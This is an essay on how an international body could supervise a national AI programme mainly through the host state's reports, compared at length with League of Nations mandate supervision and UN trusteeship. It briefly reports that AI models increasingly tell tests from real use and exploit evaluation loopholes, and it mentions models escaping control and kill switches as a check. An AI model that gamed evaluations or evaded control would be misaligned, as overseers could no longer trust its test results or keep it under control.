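# Supervising a national AI programme through the host state's own reports

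## What does it mean to supervise an AI programme through its host's reports?

An advanced AI programme is an organised effort, by a government or by companies under its laws, to build and run the most capable AI systems. It needs specialised chips, data centres to house them and staff who know how to train models. The state where these are located is the host. Other countries may want assurance about what happens there, and one way to get it is through a supervising body, an international commission or agency that examines the host's reports. The core of those reports is the declaration, a formal statement by the host of its sites, equipment or activities. A supervising body can check a declaration on site only if it has an inspection right, a legal entitlement to send people or instruments into a site. Without one, it relies mostly on documents, as the League of Nations did when it oversaw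 colonial mandates between the world wars.

As of October 2026, no international body is publicly known to supervise a national AI programme, despite calls that year for an international AI agency. International scientific assessments do exist. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, had guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It synthesises evidence but makes no policy recommendations and oversees no programme. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, most AI risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

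### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a host declares three data centres and accurately reports their addresses, the number of chips in each and the models its engineers trained there, but leaves out a fourth data centre. Its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors could check every chip at the three declared sites and find nothing wrong.

The two terms come from nuclear safeguards, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies them to computing. It distinguishes several ways a host could break a rule without being caught. The host could misdescribe what it did with its declared chips. It could describe prohibited work honestly and hope that nobody notices, for instance by declaring training data that contains forbidden biological sequences. Even a correct and complete declaration therefore doesn't prove that the host kept the rules.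 The host could also run an undeclared job in a declared data centre, or leave a whole data centre undeclared. Both are failures of completeness, but they call for different searches, since a hidden job shows up, if at all, as unexplained chip time.

A host that means to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. As Baker and colleagues point out, the overall chance of catching it is therefore roughly the lowest chance on any single route, and better detection on the other routes does little to raise it. To use invented figures, if a supervising body would catch a false account of declared work nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in ten, its chance of catching a calculating host is about one in ten. The rule is approximate, since a host might also spread small violations over several routes, but it explains why completeness matters so much when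 reports are the main evidence. Checking a declaration for contradictions mostly exposes false statements, because a consistent omission leaves few contradictions to find.

### What there is to report

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count. Baker and colleagues reserve the term "large-scale" for work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, and they estimate that frontier development in early 2025 used close to hundreds of thousands. Hardware in those quantities is hard to lose track of. They base their accounting on chips because electricity has too many other uses to serve as a measure of AI work, and data and algorithms take up almost no space.

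Data centres are physical too, but a list of large buildings can mislead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to trying to detect secret data centres. One of their reasons is distributed training, in which many sites train a single model together. A state trying to evade a limit might use several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, none of which would stand out. Even a data centre in plain view reveals little about the jobs it runs.

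A training run is the process in which chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers using a large amount of data. Once it ends, only records and the finished model are left to inspect. A run's size can be measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, which gives a supervising body some way to check a host's reports. For example, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 290 days on a hundred thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100. The supervising body can also use the number of chips and a period of time to calculate the most computing a host could have done, and the host's declared jobs should account for what it used. But that maximum is only as accurate as the chip count, and the host itself writes the list of jobs.

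Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to account for. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model, even though the original stays in place. A host could truthfully declare that the weights are in a given data centre without mentioning a copy elsewhere, and a count of chips or buildings would not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart see promise in combining strong security that stops weights from leaving a data centre with close monitoring of that centre. This would in effect tie the weights to one location, but it needs far more access than a host that only files reports has granted.

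When a host reports the scores and documents from its safety tests, the supervising body has to ask whether the host tested the model it actually uses and whether the test was any good. Even a host that reports its results faithfully can be wrong about its own system. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

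Internal use means running a model inside the programme, for example to write code or do AI research, whether or not the public ever gets it. Outsiders learn nothing about this use by studying released products. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that catastrophic risks could arise at this stage or even during training, if thieves steal the weights, developers misuse the model, or the model escapes human control. She is writing about a project under the direct control of the US government. She would have its technical teams report at fixed intervals, such as quarterly, each time "effective compute" (computing work adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. For the factor, she draws on company frameworks, which range from a doubling at OpenAI to a sixfold increase at Google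 DeepMind.

Incidents, such as a theft or a model that gets past its controls, leave traces in logs and in what the staff remember. Logs are easier to erase than memories, so Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the main ways to verify an agreement.

The people who work directly with a model learn of trouble first. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, their reports go to the project's board and nominated officials in the executive branch, to internal auditors and to a risk-monitoring team, but not to any foreign government or international agency. An international supervisor added to such a project would come last and receive what the host government chose to forward. Information could be left out at any stage, with or without the government's knowledge.

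### Four levels of access

How much a supervising body can do with a declaration depends on what else it may consult. Its access can be divided into four levels, each of which includes the powers of the one before it.

Under *reports-only* supervision, the body reads what the host sends, compares one year with the next and checks that the figures add up. It would discover the fourth data centre from the earlier example only if the host made a mistake, such as reporting the purchase of more chips than its three declared centres hold.

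*Reports plus questioning.* The body can also request documents and question officials or staff. If nobody asks, the host can hide the fourth centre by not mentioning it. A direct question about the surplus chips forces the host to admit the centre exists, refuse to answer or lie, and people must then keep up the lie. Baker and colleagues judge that interviews are simple and have precedents, but how well they work is unclear because it depends on how well the people involved can lie.

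*Reports plus outside observation.* The body also has evidence the host did not supply: satellite images, public records, or the findings of national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another from outside. A satellite might show the fourth building but not which models run there. Individual governments would also hold much of the best evidence. They can withhold it or share it selectively, and other members may have no way to verify what they get.

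*On-site inspection.* The body can send people or instruments into a site. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras without waiting for new technology, whereas most of the other methods they review need years of research. Civil nuclear energy is already inspected this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. But inspection alone doesn't show that the host's report is complete. If inspectors have the right to visit only declared sites, they will see only the three data centres on the list and could miss any that the host left out.

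### Two proposals that would leave outsiders reliant on a host

Plans to share control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could unintentionally create a supervisor that has no inspectors. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Two such plans show how this could happen.

One proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its terms. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed the system. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the US share, so the United States had to win some European support. Members had free access to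 inventions and technical data, although US arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress and expects to be wrong in its details, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Private companies would develop the AI under contract. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, and members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone, including the daily running of the project. Major decisions,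 such as which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them, for a total of 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a decision. Nothing could pass without the United States. Countries and companies could buy a further 23 per cent, but companies' shares would carry no vote. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the count excluded non-voting shares, the United States would have 52 parts in 77, or 67.5 per cent, and would reach two-thirds by itself. The only remaining restraint would be the requirement that the founders agree separately, which appears in the summary of the proposal but not in the voting clause of the draft treaty.

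The draft treaty contains much less on what members would know. Countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors, and members that trained their own large models would have to accept oversight of that training. But the treaty does not spell out a duty for the project's managers to report to members, and it has no counterpart to Intelsat's promise of technical data. A government could therefore have a vote on whether to deploy a model while depending on the United States and its contractors for the facts.

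In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) starts from existing companies. When he wrote, no international organisation ran a frontier AGI effort, and no national government was publicly known to run one. He would leave development with one or more corporations and open their shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would be primarily responsible for oversight. It would set safety standards, establish monitoring and block products it thought unsafe. Because the technology might develop too fast for ordinary regulation, he suggests that the host might even place its own representatives inside the company.

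Other governments could exert influence by voting their shares, regulating AGI products at home, suing if the company were a public benefit corporation that neglected its stated mission, pressing the host through diplomacy, invoking any international agreements and, as a last resort, seizing data centres on their own territory. Few of these would help them find out what the company is doing. A foreign shareholder learns what the company discloses to shareholders, and Bostrom says AI companies have preferred to stay private partly because disclosure rules could hand sensitive information to competitors. He mentions listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda as a way to limit such duties. He also notes that the United States can already restrict the voting rights and information access of foreign investors in its defence industry. His model is compatible with an international monitoring agreement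 but doesn't include one. Without one, outsiders would rely on the host's account of a company whose success the host may be subsidising.

Both proposals allow for remote kill switches on data centres, as a guard against a host that tries to seize the whole project. In Bostrom's version, a group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send periodic signed messages, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. In Forethought's, the leaders of all founding members would have access to the switches, and the weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These arrangements would give other governments real power over the host, without any right of inspection once the equipment was in place. But they would still need grounds for using that power, and under either plan as it stands,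 they would have to rely on the United States or the company for information about much of what goes on inside a data centre on US soil.

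## How did the League of Nations supervise mandates it could not visit?

After the First World War the Allies divided up Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. Britain and France wanted to rule their shares as colonies, but US President Woodrow Wilson objected. They compromised on the mandate, under which a state, called the mandatory power, would govern a territory for the good of its inhabitants and report on it every year to the new League of Nations. Seven governments came to hold fourteen territories under three classes of mandate. Class A covered lands supposedly close to independence, such as Syria and Palestine. Class B covered tropical Africa. Class C, which included South West Africa and Japan's Pacific islands, let the mandatory power govern almost as if the land were its own.

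Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, created the Permanent Mandates Commission to examine the annual reports and advise the League's Council on whether the powers were observing their mandates. The Commission had no inspectors and couldn't enforce its advice. Captain Benn, an opposition MP, told the House of Commons that it had to rely on written reports and cross-examination because it had no means of gathering information locally (Hansard, 1926).

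### From the annual report to the published minutes

In the summer of 1923 the Commission met in Geneva for three weeks and went through the reports on all eleven B and C territories. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) describes the routine. The governments had written their reports using a questionnaire that the Commission had drawn up two years earlier, with headings such as slavery, labour, arms traffic, education, land tenure and public finance. Each member of the Commission took charge of one or more headings. The members first discussed a report among themselves, then questioned the accredited representative, an official or diplomat the mandatory power sent to answer for it.

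Reports could arrive too late for careful reading. In 1923, the report on the British Cameroons reached Geneva on the day the session opened. South Africa's 1921 report on South West Africa had missed the 1922 session. In 1923 the Commission set it aside and examined only the newer report, as the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) record.

Even so, attentive members learned a good deal from the figures. In the South West Africa report they found £79,000 for the education of non-natives, against a grant of £765 to a mission's training college. They asked why Tanganyika, a farming territory, was importing maize and rice from India, and why a head tax in Nauru didn't appear in the island's budget. These checks for contradictions worked only where the mandatory power had supplied enough detail. Britain ran its part of Togoland as part of the neighbouring Gold Coast colony,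 and the Commission could find no useful information on public finance in the Togoland report and had to ask what currency the territory used.

Questioning sometimes revealed more than that. The British representative told the Commission that a Nigerian army detachment had recruited 189 men in the British Cameroons, and the Commission ruled that this infringed the mandate. But Britain had itself asked whether such recruitment was allowed, so the Commission had not caught it hiding anything.

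After the questioning, the Commission wrote its observations, which were mostly polite requests for fuller information in the next report. It sent them first to the mandatory power, whose representative could comment. It then sent them to the Council, which could ask the power to act on them. The Council also passed them to the Assembly, where all the League's members sat.

Publication was contentious from the start. In 1922 a New Zealand delegate, Sir Francis Bell, complained that the Commission had addressed its report to the public rather than to the Council. The Commission's Italian chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, conceded that the Council should see the observations first but insisted that they must reach the Assembly and public opinion. The practice continued, and the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session* (1930) appeared in one volume with the Commission's report to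 the Council and the representatives' comments. Readers could therefore compare a government's statements to the Commission with the Commission's assessment of them.

The rules required most of the Commission's members to come from states that held no mandates, but several of those states had colonies of their own, so the members were less independent than the rule suggests. Sir Frederick Lugard, the British member from 1923, had been governor of Nigeria. His predecessor, William Ormsby-Gore, left to become a junior colonial minister and returned to Geneva within months to answer for Britain's territories. In *The Guardians* (2015), her history of the Commission, Susan Pedersen counts five former colonial governors, ministers or high officials among its nine original members. Their experience helped them read a colonial budget, but it also meant they shared many assumptions with the officials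 they questioned.

### Complaints by way of the accused

Inhabitants of the mandates began writing to Geneva almost at once, often about events that the annual reports had left out. *Supervising Imperialism* (Hibbeln, 2013) describes the rule the Commission adopted for these petitions, which followed a British proposal of 1922. An inhabitant had to give the petition to the mandatory power, which had up to six months to forward it with its comments. If a petitioner wrote straight to Geneva, the Commission sent the letter back with instructions to submit it through the mandatory power. Organisations outside the territories could write directly, and the chairman decided whether the Commission would consider their letters.

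This protected the mandatory powers, which knew who was complaining, had time to prepare an answer, and could settle a grievance before the Commission heard of it. Settlement could also benefit the petitioner. Hibbeln finds that local governments usually dealt successfully with petitions about matters such as land use and borders before the Commission reached them. Of the more than fifty petitions concerning the B mandates between 1920 and 1939, those that criticised the administration as a whole fared badly.

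The Duala, a coastal people in the French Cameroons, petitioned the League for almost a decade. In 1929 some fifty of them signed a petition that complained about confiscated land and French rule in general, and asked for independence under the League's protection. The French commissioner suggested that a German agent must have written it. France told the League that the petitioners had pointed to nothing specific, although the petition ran to seventeen pages, with dozens more of supporting material. The Commission's rapporteur, the Spaniard Leopoldo Palacios, found it mostly inadmissible because it challenged the basis of the mandate. The Duala then hired an agent in Paris, who complained among other things that police had shot several women during a protest. France replied that a gendarme had hit nine women by accident, only one of them seriously, and had been reprimanded. The petition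 had obliged France to explain the shooting, but it produced no account other than France's.

M. J. Fortie, an American who had once owned a rubber plantation in Tanganyika, petitioned the Commission without success. He accused Britain of using taxes to force Africans into paid work, said the government's account was misleading, and asked the Commission to station an impartial observer in the territory. Britain answered his petitions almost line by line. The Dutch member who reported on them advised his colleagues to accept the British reply, and gave as one reason that Britain's latest annual report was admirable.

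### The quarrel of 1926

By 1926 the Commission wanted more information than its procedure provided. It had drafted a much longer questionnaire and asked the Council to rule on whether it could hear petitioners in person. Early that year, a Syrian delegation had come to Rome and demanded a hearing. The Commission refused under its existing rules, but one or two members met the Syrians privately.

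Britain led the opposition to the new questionnaire, which had 230 questions according to press reports. Benn said someone had reached that total by counting every question mark. Hansard records that he read out examples in the Commons, including whether the authorities exacted forced labour from people who hadn't paid their taxes, whether the law allowed corporal punishment, and whether any slave trade survived. Ormsby-Gore, replying for the government, picked other examples, including a question about the pension rights of local officials and one that seemed to be about how British Togoland would defend itself against the French. He argued that a governor who answered the same list every year would give a false picture of the country, and that it was better to ask him for a report on all aspects of it.

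Ormsby-Gore, who had served on the Commission, made a fair criticism of bad drafting. But a free-form report lets its author decide which aspects to mention. If a fixed question about forced labour goes unanswered, everyone can see the gap. Benn also recalled that Britain's representative in Iraq had once said he couldn't write his report until he had the questionnaire.

Hilton Young, another MP, opposed hearings because he thought they would put the government on trial, with its own subjects as prosecutors, and destroy its authority at home. He also feared that a hostile state could pay agents to stir up petitions. His view of how "Oriental or African peoples" understood sovereignty was a colonial prejudice, but the worry about hostile states applies to any complaints system between rivals. It is a reason to test complaints carefully, which a hearing would have helped to do. *The Times*'s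 correspondent had suggested a compromise in which a single member would interview petitioners, and Lugard endorsed it.

Britain's written reply, as the *New Zealand Herald* summarised it in *Mandates Commission* (1926), relied on a 1920 report to the Council in which the Belgian statesman Paul Hymans wrote that the Council need not examine every detail of administration. Benn quoted a statement from the same report that the Council should examine the whole administration. South Africa and New Zealand fully backed Britain. France did not object to the questionnaire in principle but thought it unnecessary, Japan found it too detailed, and Belgium warned that local officials might resist some questions. The Council sent the questionnaire back to the Commission for reconsideration. In March 1927 it left the petition procedure unchanged, and the Commission never gained the right to hear petitioners.

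### The Bondelswarts, 1922

The Bondelswarts were a small, poor people in the arid south of South West Africa, the former German colony that South Africa held under a C mandate. In 1922 some of them resisted the police after long-running disputes over land and taxes. *High Treason* (Gordon, 2022) recounts that the administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, led some 400 men against them with machine guns, cannon and aircraft. His force killed more than 115 men, women and children and lost two of its own men.

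That September, South Africa's own delegate laid Hofmeyr's report on the killings before the League's Assembly, which asked the Commission to look into the matter. Hofmeyr wrote that he had prevented a general uprising. South Africa's own inquiry disagreed with much of his report, but its three members were divided. Two described people living close to destitution and officials unfit for their work, while the third, a general, defended Hofmeyr. The inquiry also thought the troops should have called on the Bondelswarts to surrender before bombing them, according to a 1923 press cable, *Native Problem in South-West Africa*. The Commission therefore had two conflicting official accounts, both from the government it was supervising.

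The Commission still lacked the evidence behind the inquiry's findings, as Lugard pointed out. The Anti-Slavery Society, a British campaigning group, had sent the League the names of people who knew the affair well. According to the League of Nations minutes, the Portuguese member, Freire d'Andrade, wanted to ask South Africa whether it would object to the Commission hearing the society. The vice-chairman, van Rees, replied that the Commission couldn't hear everybody and mustn't appear to doubt the South African report in advance. The Commission relied on a single witness, Major Herbst, who had been deeply involved in the operation.

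Herbst dismissed his own government's inquiry as biased and unreliable. When members asked who had fired first, he answered ambiguously, and Gordon notes that they didn't press him. They still concluded that a prohibitive dog tax, a vagrancy law and discriminatory rules on cattle brands had led to the revolt. They also concluded that Hofmeyr, the administrator, had exaggerated the danger and put the revolt down too harshly. Herbst evidently hadn't expected this. After reading the draft, he asked to appear again and pleaded with the members not to damage Hofmeyr's standing.

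They missed one important record, the treason trial of the Bondelswarts' leader, Jacobus Christian. A court in South West Africa had heard sworn testimony in the case a few weeks before Herbst reached Geneva. Gordon argues that the case discredited significant parts of the official account, yet nobody raised it in the League's debates. The Council's resolution was milder than the Commission's report and deplored a lack of understanding "on both sides". Hofmeyr kept his post, but in 1925 he had to answer the Commission's questions in person in Geneva.

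### Damascus, 1925

A revolt against French rule broke out in Syria in the summer of 1925, and in October, after rebels had entered Damascus, French forces shelled the city. The annual report then before the Commission covered only the calmer months before the revolt, so it would have been useless even if everything in it was correct. The League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1925), a report to the Council, records that the Commission refused to make do with the annual report and postponed the question of Syria to an extraordinary session the following February, for which France was to supply a special report.

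Meanwhile, other accounts were reaching Geneva and the newspapers. *Druse Rebellion*, a press cable, reported that General Sarrail, the French high commissioner, had told a parliamentary committee in Paris that a few shells had ended the revolt. Another cable, *Ordeal of Damascus*, relayed an eyewitness's letter about a relentless bombardment lasting 24 hours. The fighting continued into 1926, so the shells had not ended the revolt. *Time* reported in *France Syrian Scandal* that the Commission also asked France to comment on the many petitions and protests about the bombardment.

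At the extraordinary session in Rome, members had a French memorandum and a petition from Syrian exiles who wanted France to give up the mandate. France's representative, Robert de Caix, was a former secretary-general of the French administration in Syria, so he was partly answering for an administration he had helped to run. The Commission's report, published in March 1926, criticised the earlier administration, especially its lack of continuity. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926) that five high commissioners had held office between 1919 and 1925.

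French forces bombarded Damascus again on 7 May 1926. When Henri de Jouvenel, by then high commissioner, came before the Commission, members asked him about an allegation that the attack had killed 600 people and destroyed 1,000 buildings. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, they also charged that he had demanded unconditional surrender when the rebels offered peace talks, and that his administration had censored the Commission's Rome report inside Syria. If the last charge was true, France expected the report to influence Syrians, although it had not stopped France from bombarding Damascus a second time.

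### Palestine after 1929

In August 1929 a dispute over worship at the Western Wall in Jerusalem led to riots across Palestine in which about 250 people died, Jews and Arabs in similar numbers. Britain's mandate committed it to support a Jewish national home and to protect the rest of the population. In June 1930 a British minister, Drummond Shiels, went to Geneva to explain how Britain meant to do both.

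The Commission depended less on the mandatory power for information in Palestine than almost anywhere else. Jewish and Arab organisations abroad could write to it directly, and foreign newspapers followed events in Jerusalem closely. It still had difficulty judging Britain's account. In 1930 it endorsed Britain's position that the mandate's obligations to Jews and Arabs were of equal weight and could be reconciled. Britain quoted this endorsement in a policy paper later that year, and noted with satisfaction that the Council's approval had made it authoritative. In 1937 Britain's own royal commission abandoned that position and called the obligations contradictory.

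By 1939 the Commission was willing to object to a mandatory power's policy. Britain had announced strict limits on Jewish immigration to Palestine, and four of the seven members present couldn't find the policy in conformity with the mandate. The other three thought that circumstances would justify it if the Council didn't object. The Commission as a whole agreed that the policy departed from the interpretation of the mandate that the Commission and Britain had always shared. Britain wrote to the Council in August to disagree, but war broke out in September and the Council never considered the matter.

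### Japan's harbours

Japan's mandate over its Pacific islands forbade fortifications and military bases. Judging by its reports, Japan appeared to be a model mandatory power. In 1923 the Commission praised its report for strictly following the questionnaire, but also asked for accounts separating the territory's money from Japan's.

The *Manawatu Times* (1933) reported that the Commission accepted Japan's denial of a Geneva journal article about a supposed naval base in the islands. The suspicion returned the next year, when Japan was enlarging several harbours and subsidising airports but turning away foreign ships and airmen. Members also asked about reports that Japan had refused to let American astronomers in to watch a solar eclipse, according to a cable from Geneva in *Pacific Islands*. Japan's representative, Ito, called the reports tendentious.

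Ito faced five hours of questions in November 1934. *Pacific Islands*, another press account, says he admitted that Japan had held manoeuvres in the islands, that foreign visitors were therefore unwelcome, and that Japan had spent £80,000 on four harbours in 1933. *Mandated Islands*, a newspaper item from the same month, reports that the Japanese embassy in London said trade justified the cost and 3,000-ton ships would be able to enter one of Saipan's harbours at any tide. Even if all of this was true, the harbours could still have had a military purpose, since a harbour deep enough for sugar freighters is also deep enough for destroyers. Members could compare the spending with the volume of trade, but both figures came from Japan.

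The Council asked for more details in January 1935. *Suspicions Baseless* (1935), in the *Ashburton Guardian*, reported that Dr Lange, a delegate to the League, said that September that the sums were larger than civil purposes required. In October Ito again denied that the islands were fortified, avoided questions about their strategic value and hinted that Japan might stop cooperating. *Japan and Mandates* (1935), the same newspaper's report of that session, called the questioning fruitless. Japan had announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League, so the Commission had little left to threaten it with. Japan gave up its seat on the Commission in 1938.

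One outsider who did visit, a Mr Price, saw no fortifications. In an account headlined *Mandated Islands*, he judged Saipan too exposed for a naval base but thought Palau could shelter at least fifty large warships. American forces fought a dug-in Japanese garrison on Saipan in 1944, but that is little evidence of what was there ten years earlier. Ito's denials may have been accurate when he made them, but the Commission had no means of checking.

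### Was the Commission a screen for empire?

One view is that the Commission let the victors keep their conquests under a more respectable name and gave their rule international approval. People were already saying this in 1935, when a delegate at the League warned of talk that mandates were merely camouflaged colonies. Hibbeln's work on petitions is strong evidence for this view. He finds that in every B-mandate case the Commission rejected the idea that Africans could bring about a change in the mandate.

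Pedersen's argument concerns what she calls internationalisation, which the *Times Higher Education* review of her book *The Guardians* explains as moving certain political aims and functions from the national to the international level. She doesn't claim that mandated territories were better governed. Mandatory powers had to defend their conduct in Geneva in terms they hadn't chosen, and anyone could read the minutes. Over time this changed what they could claim without an argument. In a passage Gordon quotes, Pedersen compares the Bondelswarts affair to a stone dropped into a pond, whose ripples reached South Africa's reputation, the Commission's doctrine and the behaviour of the other powers.

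Changes in the mandatory powers' language are easy to find. In 1923 representatives stated for the record that public land in Tanganyika belonged to the territory, and that Britain held crown land in Nauru only as a mandatory power. In 1925 Britain's colonial secretary spoke of the German territories "now incorporated in the British Empire". After criticism, he spoke the next year of incorporating Tanganyika "in the frame of the Empire", which Benn thought no better. The colonial secretary had changed his wording but not his policy, roughly as Pedersen's work would predict.

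The dispute of 1926 also suggests that the supervision was more than a screen. If the questioning had been harmless, Britain would have had little reason to resist more of it. Ormsby-Gore's complaint about paperwork explains some of the resistance to the questionnaire, but not why Britain called hearing petitioners dangerous. A body that existed only to provide cover would hardly have published a finding that South Africa had used excessive force.

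The four cases don't show that publicity restrained anyone in a crisis. The Bondelswarts got a critical report but little or no remedy, and Damascus was shelled again within two months of the Commission's published criticism. Britain used the Commission's statements when they suited it and disputed the rest. Scandals may be a hard test, since governments that feel threatened are the least likely to listen. On quieter matters the Commission sometimes succeeded. For example, Belgium and Britain moved the border between Ruanda-Urundi and Tanganyika after it pointed out the harm to local people. Pedersen has the stronger argument about changes in what mandatory powers said, but the older, more cynical view fits the record of what happened to people who complained.

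The Permanent Mandates Commission criticised mandatory powers most sharply when it had a second account to compare with theirs. For South West Africa, that account came from a split within South Africa's own inquiry, and for Syria it came from exiles, eyewitnesses and the press. Japan kept most foreigners out of its mandated islands and sent one representative to answer questions about them. The Commission asked him good questions in 1934 and 1935 but learned little beyond what Japan chose to tell it.

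## What did visits and petitions add under UN trusteeship?

When the League dissolved in 1946, the United Nations (UN) offered trusteeship as a successor to the mandates. It came to cover ten former mandates and the former Italian colony of Somaliland. Articles 87 and 88 of the UN Charter kept the annual report, and also let a new Trusteeship Council accept petitions and send people to each territory periodically, at times agreed with the administering authority, the UN's term for the state in charge. The Council also wrote the questionnaire on which the administering authority had to base its report, although Britain had preferred free-form reports in 1926.

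The League's commissioners sat as individual experts, but the members of the Trusteeship Council were states. Half of them administered trust territories and half did not. Each had one vote, and a simple majority decided. The minutes in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of Tanganyika* list twelve members in 1955. Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, New Zealand and the United States administered trust territories, while China, El Salvador, Haiti, India, Syria and the Soviet Union did not. A government under criticism could hope for sympathy from the five other administering states, but it also faced rivals who were happy to embarrass it.

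### Visits by appointment

Each year a visiting mission went to East Africa, West Africa or the Pacific, so a territory could expect one about every three years. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a digest of UN practice, describes how the missions worked in 1955 and 1956. Each had four members, two from administering states and two from other states. Neither mission that toured West Africa in 1955 included anyone from Britain or France, which ran all four territories there. One of these missions spent 17 days in the British Cameroons and 32 in the French Cameroons.

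That was far more than the League's commissioners ever had, but the host knew when the visitors were coming, and local officials assisted them on their travels. The Council's rules also allowed special investigations, again with the administering authority's agreement, but the Council had appointed none by 1956. When the General Assembly asked for a special mission to study whether the British and French parts of Togoland should unite, France objected that the Charter allowed only periodic visits. The Council gave the job to the regular mission already due. The Council would have struggled to send anyone at short notice to investigate an event like the shelling of Damascus.

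The missions had some independence in what they published. Each mission chose when to release its report publicly, usually two to four weeks after governments received it. The Council later printed the report with the administering authority's comments.

### Who counted as a petitioner

Inhabitants no longer had to submit petitions to the government they were complaining about. They could write to the UN or give a petition to a visiting mission, although the Council still asked the administering authority to comment. By August 1956 the Council had examined 2,624 petitions under its normal procedure and another 416 that were anonymous or raised general questions. Hibbeln counted a little over fifty for the League's B mandates in two decades. The figures cover different sets of territories, but that can't account for most of the gap.

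The volume of messages became a problem. The 1955 mission to Togoland received more than 200,000, mostly slogans about unification, and passed on fewer than a hundred as petitions. About 35,000 more accumulated from the French Cameroons, and the Council picked 506 to examine individually.

A host could no longer hold up a complaint in transit, but it could outlaw the petitioners, and the Council would then decline to hear them. France had dissolved several political organisations in the French Cameroons, and the visiting mission there refused letters sent through them. When three such organisations asked for a hearing, the Council turned them down by seven votes to five because France had declared them illegal. When its petitions committee replied to petitions the dissolved groups had sent earlier, it dropped its customary references to the petitioners and noted France's observations instead.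 UN letters to the organisations came back as undeliverable.

The Council granted some oral hearings, which the League had never done. In 1955 and 1956 it considered fourteen requests and accepted six, all from residents of the territories and on general questions.

### Tanganyika under both systems

Britain administered Tanganyika under both the League mandate and UN trusteeship. The League's Commission worked from Geneva, where it asked about Tanganyika's imports of maize and rice and got Britain to state that public land belonged to the territory. It turned down Fortie's request for a resident observer. Reporting then lapsed during the war, and the series that includes the Colonial Office's *Report by His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom of Great Britain* has no reports for 1939–46.

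A UN mission toured East Africa between July and October 1954. The General Assembly had earlier invited administering authorities to estimate how long their territories would need to reach self-government, and Britain had given no estimate for Tanganyika. The mission estimated twenty to twenty-five years. Britain opposed the estimate, and the local press was indignant. According to UN minutes, one delegate replied that the mission had a duty to give its own view because Britain had not provided the information.

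British ministers also disliked the mission's choice of informants. Hansard (1955) records a complaint that the report gave too much weight to "the Union", apparently the Tanganyika African National Union, and too little to the larger number of Africans outside it. The complaint may have had some merit, because visitors with only a few weeks will hear most from whoever is organised enough to meet them. The Council did hear others, including Sir Charles Phillips of the Tanganyika Unofficial Members' Organisation, whose hearing is in the UN Trusteeship Council minutes.

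According to Hansard, the Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the Commons in May 1955 that the Council had not endorsed the mission's main political recommendations, in particular the timetable. The mission had asked and answered a larger question than the Commission had raised in its queries about imports and land. The League's experts had worse information, yet they had agreed on a criticism of a mandatory power in the Bondelswarts affair. A mission could get the Trusteeship Council to agree on such criticism only with the votes of governments, half of which ran territories of their own.

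Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, seven years after the visit and well ahead of the timetable that Britain had thought too fast. The visit may not explain the early date, because decolonisation was under way across the region. Neighbouring Uganda and Kenya, which were never under trusteeship and had no UN visiting missions, became independent in 1962 and 1963. The Charter had also made self-government or independence the declared aim of trusteeship, so the Council was judging Britain by a different standard from the one the League had used for a B mandate.

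Visits, direct petitions, the new aim and mass nationalist parties all arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects can't be separated in Tanganyika's history. United Nations minutes from a later session show that Britain cited a speech the Colonial Secretary made in Dar es Salaam in October 1957 as proof that it meant to carry out the objectives of trusteeship. Pressure from the Council may have encouraged that speech, but so may pressure in Dar es Salaam. It is clearer that the 1954 visit put on the public record an estimate that Britain had not given.

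### The closed atolls

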